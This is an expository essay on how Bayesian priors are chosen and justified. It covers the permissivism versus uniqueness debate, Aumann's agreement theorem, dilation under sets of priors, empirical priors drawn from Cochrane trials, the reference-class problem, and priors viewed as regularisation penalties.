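Bandyopadhyay and Brittan propose that rational investigators should choose their priors within limits but need not all choose the same one. Suppose we want to know whether a straight line, a quadratic or a cubic curve describes some data. They think simpler curves should get more prior probability, but they leave open how much more. One of their priors gives the three curves 0.50, 0.25 and 0.125, and another gives them 0.63, 0.23 and 0.09, with the rest going to more complicated curves. The line is 4 times as probable as the cubic under the first prior and about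 7 times as probable under the second, and on their view an investigator may use either.

### White's pill

White's best-known argument against permissivism compares rational belief with taking a pill. It can be set out in five steps:

1. Suppose the evidence permits both believing a claim and believing its denial.
2. Then rational weighing of the evidence does not determine which of them a person ends up believing, so something unrelated to the claim's truth must do so.
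3. A belief that depends on such a factor is no more likely to be true than one caused by a randomly chosen pill.
4. Nobody who knows that a random pill caused a belief can rationally keep it.
5. So nobody can rationally hold a belief while thinking that the same evidence permits the opposite one.

White also applies the argument to standards of reasoning. A student knows that MIT teaches standards by which the evidence supports a claim, and that Berkeley teaches standards by which the same evidence supports its denial. If both sets of standards are rational, the student could settle what to believe by choosing the university with the better weather. White concludes that the student would know no more about the claim after graduating than before enrolling.

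Even if every step of the argument is right, its conclusion applies only to people who recognise that their case is permissive. Stewart Cohen and others accept this limit and think permissive cases may exist as long as nobody in them knows it. The argument would still be a problem for a statistician who publicly says that several priors are reasonable and then relies on one of them.

Schoenfield rejects the third step. She holds that people judge evidence by their own epistemic standards, which for a Bayesian are the prior, and that part of having standards is trusting them to lead to the truth. A pill that changed a person's belief but not their standards might leave them with a belief that fails those standards. If the pill changed the standards too, it would replace them with ones that the person now considers less reliable. In both cases, the person has a reason to prefer weighing the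 evidence to taking the pill. One objection is that nobody can justify their standards without relying on them. Schoenfield replies that this is equally true of people who believe in uniqueness, because they also need some standards to identify the correct ones.

This explains why a permissivist would refuse the pill, but it does not fully remove White's worry. The pessimist trusts Beta(2,8) because of Beta(2,8) itself, and someone with the opposite prior trusts that one just as much. Simpson (2017), in *Permissivism and the Arbitrariness Objection*, argues that Schoenfield's appeal to standards fails to answer the charge of arbitrariness. Simpson prefers to link the standards a person should use to their cognitive abilities, which gives different people a reason to reason differently.

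Titelbaum and Kopec also object to the third step. They compare it to inferring, from the fact that a bin holds at least one red and one green jellybean, that a random draw has an even chance of being red. If most rational standards are reliable, a person who acquires one by accident will probably acquire a reliable one. White accepts beliefs based on evidence found by accident. He once learned the year of Hume's birth by opening a random book at a random page, and saw nothing wrong with believing it. His reason is that evidence usually points to the truth, and Titelbaum and Kopec think this reason applies equally well to standards.

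To show that different methods of reasoning can all be reliable, Titelbaum and Kopec imagine ten people in a room who have the same evidence but reason differently. On every question, nine agree and one dissents, and the nine are always right. Nobody can predict who the dissenter will be, and each person dissents one time in ten. Each person can therefore be 90% confident in their own answer while knowing that someone else has reached the opposite one.

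Now suppose a member asks another member, chosen at random, who turns out to disagree. If the first member is right, the chance of picking the only dissenter among the other nine was 1/9. If the first member is wrong, everyone else disagrees. Bayes' theorem gives

(0.9 × 1/9) / (0.9 × 1/9 + 0.1 × 1) = 0.5

so the first member should become undecided. Thomas Kelly, another permissivist, had asked why two people should change their minds on meeting if they already knew that both their opinions were reasonable. In this room, they should because the meeting provides new evidence about who is right.

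The example shows that reliable methods can conflict, but a defender of uniqueness can accept it. Each member knows which answer their own reasoning produced, so the members have different total evidence. An outsider who heard only one member's answer and knew the group's record would also be 90% confident in that answer. All ten members could therefore share a single ur-prior, as Titelbaum and Kopec recognise.

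### Evidence that points both ways

White's other main argument is that a person should believe only what their total evidence supports, and that evidence supports a claim exactly as much as it counts against the claim's denial. The same evidence therefore cannot support both, so it cannot make it rational to believe the claim and also rational to believe its denial.

Kelly, Schoenfield, and Titelbaum and Kopec all argue that evidence supports a claim only relative to something else, such as a person's standards or goals. For example, after four of ten patients recover, the analyst with the flat prior lowers the probability that the next patient will recover from 50% to 42%, while the pessimist raises it from 20% to 30%. The same evidence counts against recovery for one analyst and in favour of it for the other, but neither treats it as supporting both a claim and its denial. Eagle similarly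 treats support as relative to an epistemic perspective, which need not be any actual person's attitude.

This is a fair reply, because White's argument assumes that a body of evidence supports the same conclusion for everybody, which permissivists deny. But the reply does not prove that permissivists are right. Brueckner and Bundy (2012), in *On "Epistemic Permissiveness"*, reconstruct White's arguments and find them unsuccessful. Ross (2021), in *Alleged Counterexamples to Uniqueness*, challenges the permissivists' examples. Of five supposed permissive cases that Titelbaum and Kopec had collected, Ross rejects four and slightly modifies the uniqueness thesis to accommodate the fifth.

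### Where permission ends

Permissivists also have to explain which priors reason permits. *A New Argument for Uniqueness about Evidential Support* (2023) criticizes them for concentrating on finding a single counterexample and neglecting this question.

We want to be rational because we expect it to make our beliefs more accurate. Sophie Horowitz has argued that moderate permissivists, who permit several priors but not all coherent ones, cannot justify this expectation. Someone who believes in uniqueness can hold that the one rational response is the best guide to the truth. An extreme permissivist, who permits any coherent prior, can say that everyone should expect their own coherent beliefs to be the most accurate available.

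Suppose the rational prior probabilities that a drug works are those from 0.2 to 0.6, and a doctor's is 0.6. If we measure accuracy by squared error, the doctor expects a colleague whose probability is q to have a larger error than the doctor's own by (0.6 − q)². The difference is 0.16 for a colleague at 0.2, who is rational, and 0.0025 for one at 0.65, who is not. The doctor should therefore expect the irrational colleague to be more accurate than the rational one, which makes it hard to see why the doctor would want colleagues to be rational. Someone who defends such a range could say that priors outside it have some other fault, such as making it too hard to learn from evidence, but would then have to show that the fault begins at the edge of the range.

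### The risk of error

Another explanation of why the same evidence might permit more than one response goes back to William James, who wrote that we have two aims, to believe truths and to avoid errors, and that people can weigh them differently. Kelly applied this to degrees of belief. Two people with the same evidence about an election might reasonably be 70% and 60% confident in the same result, because the second cares more about avoiding error. But anyone who is already 70% confident expects 70% to be the most accurate figure when accuracy is measured by squared error, so caution gives them no reason to move to 60%.

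Richard Pettigrew avoids this difficulty by letting a person's attitude to risk determine the prior. Before any evidence arrives, the person has no probabilities with which to calculate expected accuracy, so Pettigrew uses a rule that does not need them. In the simplest case, where the only possibilities are that a claim is true or that it is false, the person chooses a weight for the best outcome, gives the remainder to the worst, and picks the prior with the smallest weighted error.

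| Prior for the claim | Error in the best case | Error in the worst case | Weighted error, 0.7 on the best case | Weighted error, 0.3 on the best case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.7 or 0.3 | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 | 0.37 |
| 0.9 or 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.25 | 0.57 |

A cautious person, who puts a weight of 0.3 on the best case, should start with a degree of belief of 0.5, as the principle of indifference recommends. An adventurous person, who gives it a weight of 0.7, should start at 0.7 or 0.3. Both then update by Bayes' theorem, and they can rationally reach different conclusions from the same evidence because they have different attitudes to the risk of being wrong.

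This gives permissivists a principled reason for different priors, and it makes indifference a result of caution instead of a requirement for everyone. But the adventurous person must still choose between 0.7 and 0.3. Their attitude to risk is the same either way, so the choice looks as arbitrary as White's pill. The recommended prior also depends on how the person divides up the possibilities, as it did for the principle of indifference. And if every attitude to risk is rational, the rule permits any prior for a claim that is simply true or false, since a person who gives the best case a weight of 0.95 should start at 0.95 or 0.05. That puts Pettigrew's account close to the extreme view, to which Horowitz's challenge does not apply. To reach a moderate view, he would have to rule out some attitudes to risk and justify doing so.

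### Agreeing to disagree

Economists and game theorists reached the same question from another starting point. Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that if two people have the same prior, and their posterior probabilities for an event are common knowledge, those probabilities must be equal. Something is common knowledge if both people know it, each knows that the other knows it, and so on without end.

To prove this, let C be everything that is common knowledge between the two people. C is compatible with several possible states of the first person's private information. In each of them, the first person must give the event A the same probability q₁, because otherwise the second person could not be certain of q₁. The probability of A given C is an average of these identical values, so P(A | C) = q₁. The same argument for the second person gives P(A | C) = q₂. Both use the same prior P, so q₁ = q₂.

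Suppose two doctors start from the same flat prior and know that each has treated ten patients, with none in common. One has seen seven recoveries and is 67% sure that the next patient will recover. The other has seen three and is 33% sure. If they tell each other only these percentages, each can work out how many recoveries the other saw. Ten of the twenty patients recovered, so both doctors move to 50%.

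Two doctors with different priors could share all their patients' records and still disagree. After seeing the same seven recoveries in ten, the analyst with the flat prior would remain at 67% and the pessimist at 45%. Aumann's theorem therefore does not show that rational people must agree, because it assumes a common prior, which is most of what a defender of uniqueness wants to prove. It does show that when honest people reason perfectly and their opinions are common knowledge, any disagreement between them must come from different priors.

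Many economists adopted the common prior as a standard assumption, following John Harsanyi's view that differences in probability should come only from differences in information. Stephen Morris questioned the assumption in 1995. Economists accept that people have different tastes, and Savage's theory treats probabilities as equally personal. Morris found the usual defences unconvincing, including the claims that rationality requires a common prior and that models without one could explain anything.

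Robin Hanson answered with an argument about where priors come from. Suppose a coin toss sent a doctor to a medical school that produces pessimists instead of one that produces optimists. As a result, the doctor's prior probability that a drug works is 0.2, and it would have been 0.5 if the coin had landed the other way. Hanson imagines a "pre-prior", which represents the doctor's beliefs about how their prior arose as well as about the drug. He requires each prior to match it:

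prior probability of A = pre-prior probability of A, given that the doctor received this prior

If the doctor thinks the coin had nothing to do with the drug, the pre-prior probability that the drug works must be the same however the coin landed, so it cannot equal both 0.2 and 0.5. The doctor must either give up the prior or believe that the coin somehow carried information about the drug. Hanson concludes that people with different priors must also disagree about where those priors came from. Each must think that their own prior would have been different only if the facts had been different, and that variations in the other person's prior have no such connection with the facts.

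Hanson's result makes White's example about universities more precise, and it is uncomfortable for anyone who knows that upbringing or temperament shaped their prior. Its weak point is the requirement that the prior match a pre-prior. A subjectivist can deny that there is any earlier point of view from which to assess a prior, since assessment starts with the prior. That reply is stronger for an ur-prior than for a statistician's prior about a drug, because we can usually ask why the statistician is optimistic, and a coin toss would not justify that optimism.

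### Holding a set of priors

If the evidence does not favour any one prior, a person could hold a set of them. The person would update each prior by Bayes' theorem and believe only what all the results agree on. A set of our three priors would give a probability between 0.32 and 0.89 that the recovery rate exceeds one half. Holding a set is compatible with uniqueness, because the evidence might require one particular set.

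The statistician Peter Walley developed a version for counts. For a recovery rate, it uses every beta prior worth two imagined patients, however they are split between recoveries and failures. Before any data, the probability that the next patient will recover can be anything between 0 and 1, which seems a natural way to express ignorance. After seven of ten patients recover, it lies between 7/12 and 9/12, or 58% to 75%. If the priors were worth forty imagined patients instead, the range would be 14% to 94%. The analyst still has to choose how much the priors should count, as with Carnap's λ. Including every possible total does not help, because the set would always contain priors strong enough to outweigh the data, and the range would stay at 0 to 1 however many patients were observed.

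Sets of priors also give strange results when new information arrives. In White's 2010 example, a friend knows whether a drug works, and you have no idea. The friend paints over a fair coin so that you can't tell which side is heads, then writes "works" on one side and "does not work" on the other, with the true statement on the heads side. The coin lands with "works" facing up.

Suppose your set of priors gives the drug a probability of working anywhere from 0.2 to 0.8. Before the toss, every prior in the set gives heads a probability of 0.5. Once you see the word, you know that heads came up if and only if the drug works, so each prior must give the two statements the same probability. The word was equally likely whether or not the drug works, so seeing it doesn't change the probability that the drug works. Your probability for heads therefore widens from 0.5 to the range 0.2 to 0.8. The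 same would have happened if the other side had landed facing up. Teddy Seidenfeld and Larry Wasserman, who studied this effect in the early 1990s, called it dilation.

Dilation can make a cautious person, who judges bets by the least favourable prior, avoid free information. Suppose a ticket costs $40 and pays $100 if the coin landed heads. Before looking at the coin, this person values the ticket at $50 and would buy it. After looking, they value it at $20 and would refuse it. Since they know this in advance, they would rather not look.

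White took this as a reason to reject sets of priors. James Joyce, who defends them, replied that the spread is reasonable, because what you see ties the coin to a question you know almost nothing about. Each prior in the set follows Bayes' theorem, so Joyce can explain why the probability of heads changes without any mistake in updating. His reply is less satisfying about what to do with the ticket, since a person with any single prior from the set would never pay to avoid looking at the coin.

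## The prior as a frequency in a population

A doctor who interprets a screening test can often find the prior by counting. Suppose a test detects 90% of the people who have a disease (its sensitivity) and comes back negative for 95% of those who don't (its specificity). In a town where 1% of people have the disease, 10,000 tests will produce about 90 positive results from the 100 people who have it and 495 from the 9,900 who don't. A randomly chosen resident who tests positive therefore has a 90/585, or 15%, chance of having the disease. At a specialist clinic where 20% of patients have it, 10,000 tests would give about 1,800 true positives and 400 false ones, so a patient who tests positive there has an 82% chance of having it.

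In this problem the prior is the base rate, the share of the population that has the disease, so it can be plainly wrong. A doctor who used the clinic's 20% base rate in the town would tell all 585 residents with positive results that they had an 82% chance of being ill. If that were right, about 480 of them would have the disease, but follow-up would find 90. Probabilities that match the frequencies are called calibrated. Frequentists also accept this use of Bayes' theorem, since every term in it is a frequency.

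### Estimating the prior from similar cases

Follow-up can show who had a disease, but we can't observe a drug's true effect directly. We can still estimate how much true effects vary across many drugs. Each trial's estimate is the true effect plus random error, so the variance of the estimates is the variance of the true effects plus the variance of the errors. If the errors have a variance of 1 and the estimates from thousands of trials have a variance of 3, the true effects have a variance of about 2. Estimating the prior for each case from the whole collection of cases is called empirical Bayes, a name the American statistician Herbert Robbins introduced in 1956.

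van Zwet, Schwab and Senn (2021), in *The statistical properties of RCTs and a proposal for shrinkage*, did this for medicine. They collected 23,551 randomised trials from the Cochrane Database of Systematic Reviews, a large library of reviews of medical evidence, and took one main result from each. Trials measure different things in different units, so they divided each estimate by its standard error. The result, the z-value, equals the true effect divided by the standard error, plus random error with a variance of 1. The true effect divided by the standard error is the signal-to-noise ratio.

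They then fitted a mixture of four normal curves, all centred on zero, to the z-values and subtracted 1 from each curve's variance to remove the error.

| Share of trials | Standard deviation of z-values | Standard deviation of signal-to-noise ratios |
|---|---|---|
| 32% | 1.17 | 0.61 |
| 31% | 1.74 | 1.42 |
| 30% | 2.38 | 2.16 |
| 7% | 5.73 | 5.64 |

The last column is the prior. It is centred on zero because the analysis ignores the signs of the results, to avoid favouring new treatments over the ones they were compared with.

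Most of these ratios are small. Researchers usually plan a trial so that its power, the chance of a statistically significant result, is 80% or 90% if the treatment works as well as they hope. Van Zwet and colleagues estimated that, given the true effects, the median power was only 13%. In such trials, an estimate usually reaches significance only when random error exaggerates the effect. An estimate that is just significant at the 5% level typically overstates the true effect by a factor of 1.7.

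The prior corrects for this by pulling estimates towards zero, and it pulls weak results harder than strong ones. Van Zwet and colleagues applied it to ANDROMEDA-SHOCK, a trial that compared two ways of guiding treatment for septic shock, one based on how long blood takes to return to the skin after pressure and the other on lactate levels in the blood. The estimated reduction in the death rate with the skin test was 25%, but the 95% confidence interval ran from a 45% reduction to a 2% increase, and the investigators concluded that the skin test did not reduce deaths. With the Cochrane prior, the estimated reduction shrinks to about 16%, and the probability that the skin test reduces deaths is 91%, compared with 96% under a flat prior.

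This calculation uses only the result of ANDROMEDA-SHOCK and the fact that it was a randomised trial. Van Zwet and colleagues expect Bayesians to want more prior information than that and frequentists to want none, and they offer the method as an addition to either kind of analysis. *Bayesians moving from defense to offense* (2023), a blog post about the same trials, quotes the stronger opinion that ignoring thousands of earlier trials is now "kind of irresponsible".

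That seems right for an analyst who would otherwise use a flat prior, since a flat prior treats enormous effects as likely and they are rare in the database. But the Cochrane prior reflects the size of trials as well as the effects of treatments, because, as *How large should the next study be?* points out, the signal-to-noise ratio also depends on the number of patients. A trial planned for 80% power has a ratio of 2.8 if the hoped-for effect is real, whereas the median absolute ratio in the database was 0.83. If researchers ran much larger trials, a prior estimated from the old ones would pull the new estimates too far towards zero. The database probably also lacks some disappointing unpublished results, in which case typical power is even lower than 13%.

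### Coverage on average over the prior

When the prior is the real distribution of the parameter, credible intervals are calibrated. To see this, imagine drawing θ from the population, then drawing data y, and then computing a 95% credible interval C(y). For any particular y, the interval contains θ with probability 0.95, because that is how the analyst constructed it. Averaging over all the data that could arise gives

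P(θ in C(y)) = ∫ P(θ in C(y) | y) p(y) dy = ∫ 0.95 p(y) dy = 0.95

The average is over the population of true values, and the coverage at any one value can be quite different. Suppose the prior is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and one observation y has an error with standard deviation 1. The posterior then has mean y/2 and standard deviation 0.71, so the 95% interval is y/2 ± 1.39. This interval contains the true value θ whenever the error in the observation is between θ − 2.77 and θ + 2.77.

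| True value | Share of the population at least this far from zero | How often the 95% interval contains the true value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 99% |
| 1 | 32% | 96% |
| 2 | 5% | 78% |
| 3 | 0.3% | 41% |

If the true value is 3, a typical observation is about 3, and the interval runs from 0.1 to 2.9 and just misses it. The usual confidence interval, y ± 1.96, covers the true value 95% of the time, whatever that value is, but it is 41% wider. So the prior shortens the interval for everyone but gives poor coverage for a few unusual cases. Röver and colleagues describe the same pattern for priors on heterogeneity, where intervals cover too often when the true heterogeneity is small and not often enough when it is large.

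This trade-off is good for someone who will analyse many cases from the population and cannot tell in advance which are unusual, but it is bad if the prior is wrong. If the true values had a standard deviation of 3 and the analyst still assumed 1, the intervals would contain the true value only 62% of the time on average.

Unlike confidence intervals, calibrated intervals also keep their 95% coverage when people pay attention only to striking results, because the 95% holds for each possible result. Van Zwet, Więcek and Gelman (2024) tested this in *Meta-analysis with a single study*, using a prior estimated from 1,635 Cochrane meta-analyses containing 18,368 trials. They simulated a copy of the database with known true effects, then analysed each simulated trial alone.

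| Method | Typical error, all trials | Coverage, all trials | Typical error, significant trials | Coverage, significant trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual estimate and confidence interval | 0.38 | 95% | 0.42 | 90% |
| Bayesian estimate and credible interval | 0.29 | 95% | 0.29 | 95% |

(The typical error is the root mean squared error, in standard deviations of the outcome.) The simulated effects came from nearly the same distribution as the prior, which partly explains the good coverage. They therefore checked the method on the real data by comparing each trial's estimate with the combined result of the other trials of the same treatment. The Bayesian method reduced the mean squared error by 0.19, close to the 0.16 in the corresponding simulation. *Evaluating a shrinkage estimator for the treatment effect in clinical trials*, which compared the earlier Cochrane method with the usual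 estimate, also found smaller errors and better coverage. These are strong results for the database as a whole, but for treatments with large true effects the usual estimate was more accurate in the simulation, as we would expect from the table for the normal prior.

### Which population?

A town resident who goes to the specialist clinic belongs to both populations. A positive test means a 15% chance of disease in the town population and an 82% chance in the clinic population. Here the clinic's figure is clearly better, because people usually have a reason for going there. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach proposed the general rule that we should use the narrowest group for which we have reliable figures. But the narrowest possible group contains only the patient, and two groups for which we have figures may overlap without either containing the other.

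Philosophers call this the reference-class problem. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem At Scale in Machine Learning* (Roth and Tolbert, 2025) retells an example about a rodeo that many people entered without paying. One attendee, Alfred, is Canadian and a former boy scout. Of everyone there, 99% failed to pay, compared with 33% of the Canadians and 10% of the former boy scouts. Nobody has a figure for Canadian former boy scouts, because Alfred is the only one.

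Hájek argued in 2007 that every interpretation of probability faces this problem, not only those that define probability as frequency. Devanesan applies Hájek's argument to medicine in reply to Jonathan Fuller, who had proposed that doctors should treat probabilities as degrees of belief about individual patients. Devanesan answers that a doctor still has to decide which facts should constrain the belief, and that choosing between the town's figure and the clinic's is the same problem. A subjectivist can avoid the problem by denying that any frequency has to constrain belief, but then has no advice to give the doctor.

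Two surveys that Röver and colleagues quote show how much the choice can matter. Both concern heterogeneity between studies whose results are standardised mean differences, which are differences between two groups in units of the outcome's standard deviation. In medicine, Rhodes, Turner and Higgins (2015) fitted a distribution to 6,492 Cochrane meta-analyses (*Predictive distributions were developed for the extent of heterogeneity in meta-analyses*). In psychology, van Erp, Verhagen and colleagues (2017) collected published estimates from 1990 to 2013, of which 189 are on the standardised mean difference scale (*Estimates of between-study heterogeneity for 705 meta-analyses reported in Psychological Bulletin*).

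| Survey | Median heterogeneity | Value that 95% fall below |
|---|---|---|
| Cochrane meta-analyses | 0.18 | 2.43 |
| *Psychological Bulletin* | 0.20 | 0.66 |

The two surveys' medians almost agree, but their upper ends are far apart. An analyst who pools three trials of a psychological therapy for depression could reasonably base a prior on either survey. The probability that the heterogeneity exceeds 0.66 is 5% under the psychology survey and about 18% under the Cochrane distribution. Three trials are too few to settle how large the heterogeneity is, and the larger it is, the less certain the analyst should be about the therapy's average effect.

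The gap may come entirely from the surveys' different methods rather than from a difference between medicine and psychology. The Cochrane figures come from a fitted curve with a long upper tail, which describes the heterogeneity to expect in a future meta-analysis, while the psychology figures summarise published estimates. Because the two surveys differ in both subject and method, we can't tell how much each contributes to the gap.

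Even within one database, an analyst has to choose which group of meta-analyses to base the prior on. Rhodes and colleagues found that the variance between studies was about 0.12 times as large for respiratory diseases as for cardiovascular disease, and 10.4 times as large for cancer. They had only 24 cancer meta-analyses, however, and the credible interval for the cancer ratio ran from 2.5 to 46. A narrower group is more relevant but usually contains less data.

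Drug trials show the same trade-off. *A proposal for informative default priors scaled by the standard error* (2020) estimates a prior from only 178 Cochrane trials, all of them late-stage (phase 3) comparisons with a placebo. A new trial of that kind belongs to both this group and the full set of 23,551 trials. If it finds a just-significant benefit of 10 units, the prior from all the trials reduces the estimate to about 6.3, and the phase 3 prior to about 8.7.

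Analysts can make the choice of group matter less by estimating many groups together, so that small groups borrow information from the rest. *Empirical prior distributions for Bayesian meta-analyses of binary and time to event* (2023) does this for medical topics. Its prior for treatment effects is about twice as wide in anaesthesia as in breast cancer, and it provides a usable prior for back and neck problems even though that topic has only 14 comparisons. For heterogeneity, *Predictive distributions for between-study heterogeneity and simple methods for their application* provides priors for 80 settings, defined by the type of outcome and the treatments compared, and a general one for all of healthcare. These methods are better than choosing one group, but analysts still have to decide which features define the groups.

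A new case may also not resemble a random draw from any group. In *FDA Draft Guidance for the Use of Bayesian Methods in Clinical Trials*, a 2026 comment on proposals from the US drug regulator, Gelman, van Zwet and Więcek recommend treating a trial's effect as a random sample from "some hypothetical population". But a company picks a drug for a late-stage trial because it looked promising, not at random. Whether that drug is exchangeable with earlier ones is a judgement of the kind de Finetti described, and two analysts can differ on it even if they agree on every figure in the database.

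Roth and Tolbert argue that the problem shrinks for anyone who makes many predictions. Suppose two hospital models are equally accurate overall, but one gives 500 patients a 15% chance of returning within twelve weeks and the other gives the same patients 82%. At least one model must be badly wrong about this group. By counting how many patients return, the hospital can find out which and correct it. Two models therefore cannot remain equally well supported while disagreeing widely about a large part of the population. A regulator that judges hundreds of drugs could compare two reference classes similarly, by checking which one better predicts the results of later, larger trials. Roth and Tolbert accept that this does not solve the problem for a single individual. Both models may be wrong about one of the 500 patients, and one person's outcome is too little evidence to show it.

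## The regularisation view: priors that restrain noisy estimates

An analyst who has no suitable group of earlier cases may still want to shrink an estimate that looks exaggerated. On the regularisation view, a prior is justified if it keeps sparse or noisy data from producing extreme estimates. Statisticians who never mention priors do the same thing by penalising extreme estimates, and the two methods are often mathematically identical.

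### A prior as a penalty

Suppose we want a single best value for θ and choose the posterior mode, the value at which the posterior is highest. Taking logarithms of Bayes' theorem gives

log p(θ | y) = log p(y | θ) + log p(θ) − log p(y)

The last term does not involve θ, so the mode maximises the log-likelihood plus the log prior. Equivalently, it maximises the log-likelihood minus a penalty, −log p(θ), which is large where the prior is low. Under a flat prior the penalty is the same everywhere, so the mode is the maximum likelihood estimate, the value of θ that makes the data most probable.

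In a regression, we predict each outcome yᵢ by multiplying several variables xᵢⱼ by unknown coefficients βⱼ and adding up the results. Let the errors be normal with variance σ², and give each coefficient a normal prior with mean 0 and variance τ². Apart from constants, the log-likelihood is minus the sum of squared errors divided by 2σ², and the log prior is −Σ βⱼ²/(2τ²). Multiplying both by −2σ² shows that the posterior mode minimises

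Σ (yᵢ − Σ xᵢⱼβⱼ)² + (σ²/τ²) Σ βⱼ²

This is ridge regression, a standard non-Bayesian method. The strength of its penalty is the ratio of the noise variance to the prior variance, so noisier data or a narrower prior pulls the coefficients harder towards zero.

With a Laplace (double-exponential) prior, whose density is proportional to e^(−|β|/b), the same steps give

Σ (yᵢ − Σ xᵢⱼβⱼ)² + (2σ²/b) Σ |βⱼ|

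This is the lasso, which Robert Tibshirani introduced in 1996. Here the strength depends on the noise variance divided by the prior's scale b, which is not quite a ratio of variances.

The two penalties behave differently. Suppose we measure one quantity once, with an error variance of 1, and set τ² = 1 and b = 1.

| Measurement | Normal prior, mode (ridge) | Laplace prior, mode (lasso) | Laplace prior, mean |
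|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 2 | 2.03 |
| 10 | 5 | 9 | 9.00 |

Ridge halves every measurement. The lasso sets measurements between −1 and 1 to exactly zero and moves larger ones 1 closer to zero, so analysts use it to pick out the few variables that matter.

Those zeros come from taking the posterior mode. With a measurement of 0.5, the posterior under the Laplace prior gives no probability to a value of exactly zero and 63% to positive values. *A Bayesian Lasso based Sparse Learning Model* (2019) points out that a fully Bayesian analysis would normally report the posterior mean or median, and that the Bayesian lasso therefore selects no variables.

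The mode also depends on the scale. After seven recoveries in ten, the posterior from a flat prior on the recovery rate peaks at 0.70. If we convert the same posterior to log-odds, it peaks at a value equivalent to a rate of 0.67. A penalty therefore matches a particular prior only once we have fixed the scale.

Many people who use ridge regression try several penalties and keep the one that best predicts data they had set aside. They treat τ² as a setting to adjust and don't need an opinion about it. The equivalence with a normal prior therefore doesn't show that people using ridge regression believe their coefficients follow a normal distribution.

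### An infinite estimate

Some data give no finite estimate without a restraint. Logistic regression predicts a yes-or-no outcome by adding up effects on the log-odds. In *A weakly informative default prior distribution for logistic and other regression models*, Gelman, Jakulin and colleagues (2008) used this method to predict Republican votes in US presidential elections from sex, race and income. In the 1964 survey, none of the black respondents supported the Republican candidate, Barry Goldwater. Statisticians call this separation, meaning that a variable perfectly predicts the outcome for some or all of the people in the data.

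Suppose there were 20 such respondents and the only unknown is β, the log-odds that a member of this group votes Republican. The probability that none of the 20 does is 1/(1+e^β)^20, which is 0.87 if β is −5 and 0.999 if β is −10. As with the single patient in the first section, the likelihood keeps rising towards one as β falls, so the maximum likelihood estimate is minus infinity. Software still prints an estimate, but its value depends on when the program stopped searching. A common remedy is to drop the variable, which often means discarding the best predictor in the data.

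Gelman and colleagues proposed a weakly informative prior, one strong enough to exclude absurd values but too weak to determine the answer by itself. They reasoned that few variables have effects as large as 5 on the log-odds scale, which would move a probability from 1% to 50%, or from 50% to 99%. They first put all the variables on a common scale, because otherwise the prior would restrain a coefficient for age differently depending on whether age was recorded in months or years. They then gave each coefficient a Cauchy prior, a bell-shaped curve with very fat tails, centred on 0 with a scale of 2.5. For the 20 voters, this prior moves the estimate from minus infinity to −4.0, which corresponds to a 1.8% chance of voting Republican.

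In a survey of homeless people with HIV, fitting the model without a prior gave one coefficient as −20.99, with a standard error of 889. The same prior changed it to −6.74, with a standard error of 1.22, and changed every other coefficient by less than 1. In an experiment that gave a toxin to twenty animals, the prior reduced the estimated effect of the dose from 10.2 to 5.4. The data had no separation, but they were weak enough for the prior to matter.

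This prior describes neither its inventors' beliefs nor a population of coefficients. It gives a probability of about 30% to coefficients beyond 5 in either direction, and 16% to coefficients beyond 10, whereas they wrote that true coefficients are almost always well below 5. When they compared priors by how well the resulting estimates predicted held-out cases in 45 public data sets, a scale of 0.75 did best on average. They still recommended 2.5 because they thought a default should contain less information than the analyst has.

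That is a sensible policy for software that people will use on problems its designers haven't seen, but the strength of the restraint is still a matter of taste. For the 20 voters, a scale of 0.75 gives an estimate of −3.6 and a scale of 10 gives −5.5. All three estimates make a Republican vote very unlikely, and the data are not enough to tell which is closest. Gelman and colleagues accept that any choice is arbitrary. They also answer the objection that a method which always returns an answer hides the problem. An analyst can still run the unrestrained version, they reply, and separation is evidence of a strong effect, so dropping the variable would discard useful information.

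### Two transplant trials

The liver-transplant trials from the first section give an example of the same kind of restraint applied to a different unknown. Both tested interleukin-2 receptor antagonists, drugs that suppress the immune system, in children. In one trial, 14 of 61 treated children had an acute rejection, against 15 of 20 in the control group. In the other, 4 of 36 treated children did, against 11 of 36 controls. The log odds ratios are −2.31 and −1.26, with standard errors of 0.60 and 0.64. Negative values favour the drug.

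If the true effect varies between trials with standard deviation τ (the heterogeneity), each estimate has a variance of its squared standard error plus τ². The combined estimate weights each trial by one over that variance. For a fixed τ and a flat prior on the average effect, this gives:

| Heterogeneity τ | Combined log odds ratio | 95% interval for the odds ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.82 | 0.07 to 0.38 |
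| 0.5 | −1.81 | 0.05 to 0.50 |
| 1 | −1.79 | 0.03 to 0.85 |
| 10 | −1.79 | 0.0000002 to 180,000 |

The heterogeneity, τ, hardly affects the combined estimate, because the two trials are almost equally precise, but it does determine the width of the interval. The trials are compatible with values of τ from 0 to 10 or more, because a difference as large as theirs, 1.05, is only about eight times less probable if τ is 10 than if τ is 0. As τ increases, the likelihood falls so slowly that the area under it is infinite, so a flat prior on τ does not give a valid posterior.

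Röver and colleagues used a half-normal prior with scale 0.5, the right-hand half of a normal curve centred on zero. Its logarithm is −2τ² plus a constant, so it subtracts 2 from the log-likelihood at τ = 1 and 200 at τ = 10. The resulting log odds ratio is −1.81, an odds ratio of 0.16, with an interval from about 0.05 to 0.50. The posterior for τ barely differs from the prior.

The restraint clearly improves on a flat prior, since nobody thinks a drug could cut the odds of rejection a millionfold in one hospital and raise them a thousandfold in another. But the prior also affects how much weight reasonable values get, because the data cannot distinguish a τ of 0.2 from a τ of 1. An analyst with a wider prior would therefore report a wider interval. Röver and colleagues supported their scale with a large collection of earlier meta-analyses and a related meta-analysis in adults, so their prior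 was partly an empirical claim about how much effects vary between studies.

### Reading the prior together with the likelihood

How much restraint an analysis needs depends on how much the data can show. Gelman, Simpson and Betancourt (2017) illustrate this in *The prior can often only be understood in the context of the likelihood* with a published claim that beautiful parents have more daughters. In a survey of about 3,000 people, the most attractive parents had 8 percentage points more girls than the others, with a standard error of 3.3 points. But the proportion of girls among births is very stable at about 48.5%, and the known differences between groups of parents are around half a point or less.

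| Prior for the true difference | Posterior mean | Probability that attractive parents have more girls |
|---|---|---|
| Flat | 8 points | 99% |
| Normal, standard deviation 0.5 points | 0.2 points | 64% |
| Normal, standard deviation 0.1 points | 0.007 points | 53% |

With the flat prior, an analyst would be almost sure of a conclusion that the survey was far too small to support. The same flat prior and sample size would do no harm in a study where the true difference is 5 points or more. We can't call the flat prior weak or strong until we know how precise the data are and how large the effect might be.

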